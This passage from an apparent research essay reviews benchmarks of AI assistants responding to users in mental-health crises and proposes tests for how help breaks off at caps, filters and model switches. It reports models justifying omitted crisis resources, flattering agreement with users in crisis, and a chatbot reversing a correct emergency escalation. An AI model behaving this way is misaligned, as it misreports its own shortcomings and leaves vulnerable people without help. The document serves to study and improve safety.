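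Rein and colleagues ran 25 models through the conversations three times each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%, largely because it often failed to notice the crisis. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%. The clinicians had an advantage because they could see the rubric while they worked, but their score shows that one reply can satisfy nearly every item. The best model met every item in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model in only 2.3%.

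The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving practical help.

| What the items cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Making no harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable crisis services and other resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
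| De-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the assistant isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The weak result on de-escalation is the most worrying for someone in Dana's position, because a safety plan is mostly practical steps. The low figure for disclaimers matters less, because the AI model that drafted the rubrics put a disclaimer item in every draft, and the clinicians left these items with only about 5% of the total weight.

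Models averaged 68.5% in conversations with several user messages and 74.2% when the user wrote only once. The longer conversations may be harder or have more demanding rubrics, so the gap doesn't prove that models get worse as a chat goes on.

### Noticing a crisis but leaving out a step

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources, such as the specific service the situation called for. Even the strongest model did this in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

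An assistant can miss an item and still direct the user to human help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations and found that 18% offered no route to human help in the final reply, and 5.5% offered none at any point. Since 35.3% of fully recognised crises had a missing item, this suggests that about 6% of all such crises ended with a reply that offered no route to human help, and about 2% never included one.

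Some steps count as missing because only the final reply is scored. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had suggested human help earlier but didn't repeat it at the end. Not repeating it is sometimes a fault, but if Dana already has a crisis number at turn 30, she needs help with the text to Jo more than she needs the number again.

Rein and colleagues showed models their own incomplete replies beside replies that included the missing step. When given the wording of the rubric item, the models could usually tell which reply met it. Without the wording, they mostly preferred their own reply, and in 39.4% of their explanations about missing resources, they argued that leaving the step out was right. A model's explanation may not describe the real cause, but another study found something similar.

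In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play teenagers in conversations with 18 chatbots, nine of which save the reasoning they write before each reply. When that reasoning identified a risk but included only part of the right response, 58% of the replies failed, not much better than the 66% that failed when it missed the risk altogether. When the reasoning included everything required, the failure rate fell to 14%. When a chatbot knowingly skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused it. Better detection may therefore help little unless the model also plans the full response, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that labels alone didn't make replies safer.

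### How far to trust the DistressBench scores

Longer replies tend to score higher here, as on HealthBench. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and it fell from first place to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since including a crisis line and a safety plan takes space, but a frightened person may not read such a long reply.

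The conversations are also short. Of the 419 with more than one user message, 416 have exactly three. Dana first hints at suicide in her third message, so a conversation of that length would end before she and the assistant began the plan. It would also miss most of the decline in invitations to keep talking that Judd and colleagues measured over seven messages. The user's messages are fixed, so the user can't answer a question, calm down or become angry in response to the model's replies.

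A Gemini model drafted most of the rubrics and reference replies. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own, but the drafting instructions determined the seven categories.

It's also uncertain how closely the score tracks good care. By the clinicians' own count, replies they said they would send met 66.5% of the rubric items, while replies they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed on which replies they would send. A score of 88.4% therefore shows that a model met most of the rubric items, but not how much of the needed care it gave.

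Rein and colleagues also published 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, between testers and one Gemini model. Eighteen contained at least one serious fault, most often flattering agreement with a user in crisis. The testers were trying to cause failures, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

### Other benchmarks, from one message to thirty turns

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on more than 2,000 single messages from public datasets, using an AI judge to rate the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5. Overall, no model had more than 2.8% of its replies rated harmful, but about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. On messages about self-harm, the harmful share ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 nano to 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. The models saw each message without any conversation history, so the study did not test whether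 they would abandon a user after starting to help.

In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an AI model plays 100 invented people with different levels of suicide risk, in conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, gave support and was honest about its limits. Rein and colleagues cite a study that used this benchmark to test ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. DistressBench found the same weakness.

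VERA-MH lets its simulated users end a conversation when they expect nothing more of value, and many did, apparently out of frustration. But the benchmark treats every conversation as independent, and the judge receives only the model's text, not pop-ups, timers or transfers to human staff. A product could therefore show Dana a hotline card, or cut her off when she reaches a usage cap, without changing its score.

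Results are much worse for people who only hint at distress. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, gave six models the same everyday conversation of 21 user messages. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread across the conversation. Mental health support workers had decided what response each case needed. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs were all in the last message, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. The two Claude models declined much less when the signs were spread out, with Opus 5 falling from 97% to 87% and Sonnet 5 from 68% to 59%.

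The support workers set a demanding standard. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations but met the standard in only 3%. Still, the workers expected nearly the same response whether the signs were spread out or given together, because the person's difficulties were the same. An assistant that doesn't connect a user's hints won't start helping, so a test that only covers how it stops helping would miss this failure.

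Mock and colleagues allowed up to 20 exchanges. A short instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager, and how to keep teenagers safe, reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The instruction didn't help with indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots failed to respond to properly 52% of the time. The scoring was strict, because a chatbot that failed an item in any version of a scenario failed it for the whole scenario.

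*SIM-UT* (2026) tests medical chatbots in conversations with simulated patients. The chatbots can hand a patient over to a clinician, which ends the simulation. One chatbot correctly escalated an emergency, then reversed its decision when the patient played down the symptom without giving any new information. An assistant could make the same mistake if Dana wrote that she was probably overreacting.

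| Benchmark | Length | Source of the user's messages | How the help can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | One message | Public datasets | There is only one reply |
| Rein and colleagues | Mostly one or three user messages | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | A reply comes back blank by accident |
| Belli and colleagues | Up to 30 turns | An AI model | The simulated user leaves |
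| Peart and colleagues | 21 user messages before scoring | A fixed script | The script allows no break |
| Mock and colleagues | Up to 20 exchanges | An AI model | The chatbot refuses a request, and the user can reply |
| *SIM-UT* | Up to 10 user messages | An AI model | The chatbot passes the user on, or the user leaves |

### When a model returned nothing

DistressBench accidentally produced the closest thing to a measurement of an assistant leaving a conversation. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts. Rein and colleagues traced the empty replies to a filter somewhere in the service they used to reach the model, but they couldn't tell which company ran it. The consumer app may not have the same filter.

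The filter mostly blocked the wrong conversations. It blocked the final reply in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

When a model gave a blank reply, its next reply was also blank in 79 of 93 cases. The testing software was partly responsible, because it added the blank reply to the conversation history and then sent the next scripted message. A real user would probably have asked why the assistant hadn't answered. The clinicians had written their rubrics for conversations without gaps, so the scores don't measure whether a model that recovered acknowledged the silence.

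The blanks also distorted the comparison between versions. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, by 71.6% to 69.4%, because it returned fewer blanks. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, by 74.9% to 72.6%. A test of exits should therefore report how often help breaks off separately from how good the replies are.

### When to trust an AI judge

Most of these benchmarks depend on AI judges, because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies. To choose theirs, Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians to mark replies in 75 of the conversations, then compared their verdicts with those of 455 possible panels of three AI judges. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 among the clinicians and 0.73 between the clinicians and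 the best panel, partly because a majority of three evens out individual mistakes.

An entirely different panel of judges ranked the 25 models in almost the same order but scored them 4.5 percentage points lower on average. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the scores. If a regulator required a score of, say, 75%, whether some models passed would depend on which judges it chose.

High agreement can also be misleading. In the study by Mock and colleagues, the AI judge matched the clinicians' majority view in 91% of cases, but most of those cases concerned whether an item applied to the conversation. On the 58 cases that involved rating a response, agreement was only 0.66 on a scale similar to kappa.

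How much clinicians agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. The DistressBench clinicians gave the same verdict on 89.5% of items about resources, where they had to look for something specific in the reply, and on 75.1% of items about whether the reply recognised the person's distress. Their safety ratings for each turn had a kappa of about 0.03, barely better than chance. Peart and colleagues describe a study in which three psychiatrists also agreed poorly about 360 chatbot replies, because some put safety first and others put engagement or cultural context first.

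An exit test can avoid much of this difficulty by using factual questions. Two people are more likely to agree on whether the reply mentioned Jo than on whether it felt like abandonment. Some items need no judge because the product's log records whether a warning appeared before the cap and how many replies were left.

### Running the same conversation with and without a break

Mock and colleagues already use the most important part of the method, which is to copy the conversation when the chatbot offers help or sets a limit, then continue each copy with a different response from the teenager. In one comparison, the teenager either accepts or declines outside help. Without the instruction about teenagers, the chatbot failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager declined. The copies were identical up to the teenager's response, so the difference came from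 that response.

An exit test would keep the user the same and change what the product does. Clinicians would write the opening situation and some private facts, such as what is in the flat and whether Jo is awake. An AI model would play the user until it had disclosed a crisis and the assistant had started helping. The tester would then copy the conversation, let one copy continue normally and add a break to each of the others.

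| Break | How the tester causes it | What is remembered | What is said | What is handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context limit | Fill the thread with old work emails | The next reply returns to the text to Jo | The user learns that some older text is gone | The summary includes the plan and the promises |
| Refusal trigger | Put a phrase that the filter flags in a harmless message | The reply after the refusal returns to the plan | The assistant still responds to the person | Any service it names is open and in the right country |
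| Usage cap | End the session after a set number of replies | On the user's return, the assistant asks how they are | A warning came early enough to finish a step | The user has someone else to contact |
| Model switch | Change the model between two replies | The new model keeps the earlier promises | The user doesn't have to explain everything again | The new model gets a note of what the user said and when |

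The tester has to make the copies before any warning appears. If the product warns the assistant well before a cap at turn 30, the assistant may deal with the flat earlier, and a copy made at turn 30 would not show that benefit. The tester should also vary when the break comes, because if it always came at turn 30, a developer could train a model to behave well just before then.

The test must run on the whole product, because a model accessed through an API may have no cap, card or filter. Outsiders can run some of the tests with ordinary accounts. For the rest, the company would need to provide a test version that lets outsiders trigger each break.

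Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs and counts an ending as good if the surroundings are safer and Jo has replied. These are invented results:

- 90 pairs end well both with and without the break.
- 70 end well only without it.
- 10 end well only with it.
- 30 end badly both times.

The break reduces the share of conversations that end well from 160 of 200 to 100 of 200, a drop of 30 percentage points. Models don't write the same reply every time, so some pairs would differ even if neither copy had a break. The tester can measure how often this happens by continuing some conversations twice with no break.

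A weighted average alone would be a poor way to score an exit. The typical DistressBench rubric has 120 points. If a 15-point item forbade false promises of help, a reply that announced a nonexistent counsellor could still score 87.5%, almost as high as the best model. The whole run should fail if the assistant invents a handoff, or if it leaves someone in immediate danger with no warning and nobody to contact when the product could have prevented it.

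Averaging over turns can also hide failures late in a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* counts a chatbot as recognising risk if it responds properly in at least 60% of the turns where risk is present and misses none about planning or acting on suicide. A chatbot could therefore pass after responding well to the first six of ten such turns and ignoring the last four, if those four concerned suicidal thoughts without a plan.

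### How many clean runs are enough?

A product that passes 20 runs in a row may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
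|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Zero failures in 300 runs means the failure rate is probably below about 1%. If one run fails, the tester needs roughly 475 runs in total to support the same claim. Peart and colleagues ran some models 30 times per condition, which was plenty to detect the large differences they found. But 30 perfect runs would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

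The result applies only to the kind of conversation and break tested. Three hundred runs of Dana's night would reveal little about how the model does with a teenager or someone with psychosis, so it's better to use many different conversations. A product would also need about 300 clean runs for each kind of break, because a reliable warning before a cap doesn't help when the model changes.

If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, 300 clean runs limit the true failure rate to about 1.25%, not 1%. If it wrongly fails one good run in 100, it will probably report about three failures in 300 even for a perfect product. People should therefore read every failed run and a sample of the passes.

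Even a 1% failure rate can affect many people. If 5% of the 1.35 million people a week in NPR's estimate for ChatGPT ran into a break during a crisis, that rate would mean 675 bad exits a week. The 5% is invented, and a company could replace it with the real figure from its logs.

Cost is not a good reason to skip the test. Belli and colleagues estimate that running and judging the 200 conversations they recommend costs about $220 per provider. At that price, running each of the four breaks 300 times, with an undisturbed copy of every run, would cost about $2,600. Testing a whole product would cost more because of the engineering, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

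### What simulated users can't show

In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs per message and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues made them terser and let them end the conversation, but note that there is still no agreement on what a realistic conversation looks like. Clinicians may judge realism by their memory of therapy sessions, where people talk quite differently than they do to a chatbot.

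Another problem is that a simulated user can't be hurt. The AI model playing Dana might write that she felt rejected by the hotline card, but that would only show what the model predicts such a person would write, not whether a real user would call Jo, go to sleep or come to harm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which checked an earlier version of VERA-MH against clinicians' ratings, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the benchmark's results carry over to real conversations and outcomes.

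Stamatis and Hull (2026) make a similar complaint about small simulated test sets, and compare them with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Stamatis works for Slingshot AI, which makes such a chatbot and so has an interest in the results. An audit is still useful because it can find breaks and phrasings that test designers didn't think of. A company could look for every conversation where its filter, cap or model switch took effect soon after a disclosure, remove the identifying details from the worst cases, and turn them into new tests.

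Simulations are even less reliable for testing what happens over weeks. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes testing whether support comes at the right time in a person's recovery and whether anything important is missing. It warns that simulated users may misrepresent real people and their illnesses, but also that collecting real long-term data is difficult, expensive and ethically fraught. An exit test that ends the next morning avoids some of this uncertainty, but it can't show whether the user will trust an assistant or another person to help in the next crisis.

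### Studying what happens to real people

Researchers can't ethically cut off people in crisis as an experiment, but they can test improvements. A company about to introduce warnings before users reach its usage caps could give them to a randomly chosen half of its users first and to everyone else a month later. Nobody would get a worse product than they had before. The test is acceptable only if there's real doubt about the change, for example because a countdown might make frightened people feel rushed. If a company already knows that its product announces handoffs that don't happen, it should fix this for everyone.

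Researchers could also study service outages, which end conversations regardless of what the user is saying. They could compare people who were in a crisis conversation when the service failed with people who had similar conversations at the same hour a week earlier. From the logs, they could see who came back and whether those people mentioned having reached anybody. They could not learn what happened to the people they most need to know about, those who never returned.

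To learn about them, researchers would have to contact users, which requires permission. It would be better to ask for it on an ordinary day than during a crisis. Users could agree in advance that a trained person may contact them after a difficult conversation, choose a safe way to be reached, and withdraw at any time. People who hide their distress from everyone may well refuse, so the results would probably describe users with more support than Dana has.

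The size of the study depends largely on the outcome it measures. Researchers would need almost 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 3% to 2.5%. They would need about 1,100 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of users who reach another person that night. A study of that size is realistic, and it would measure what a referral is meant to achieve, although users who reach someone may still not be safe. An independent group should monitor the results during the study and be able to stop it if the new exit seems to be causing harm.
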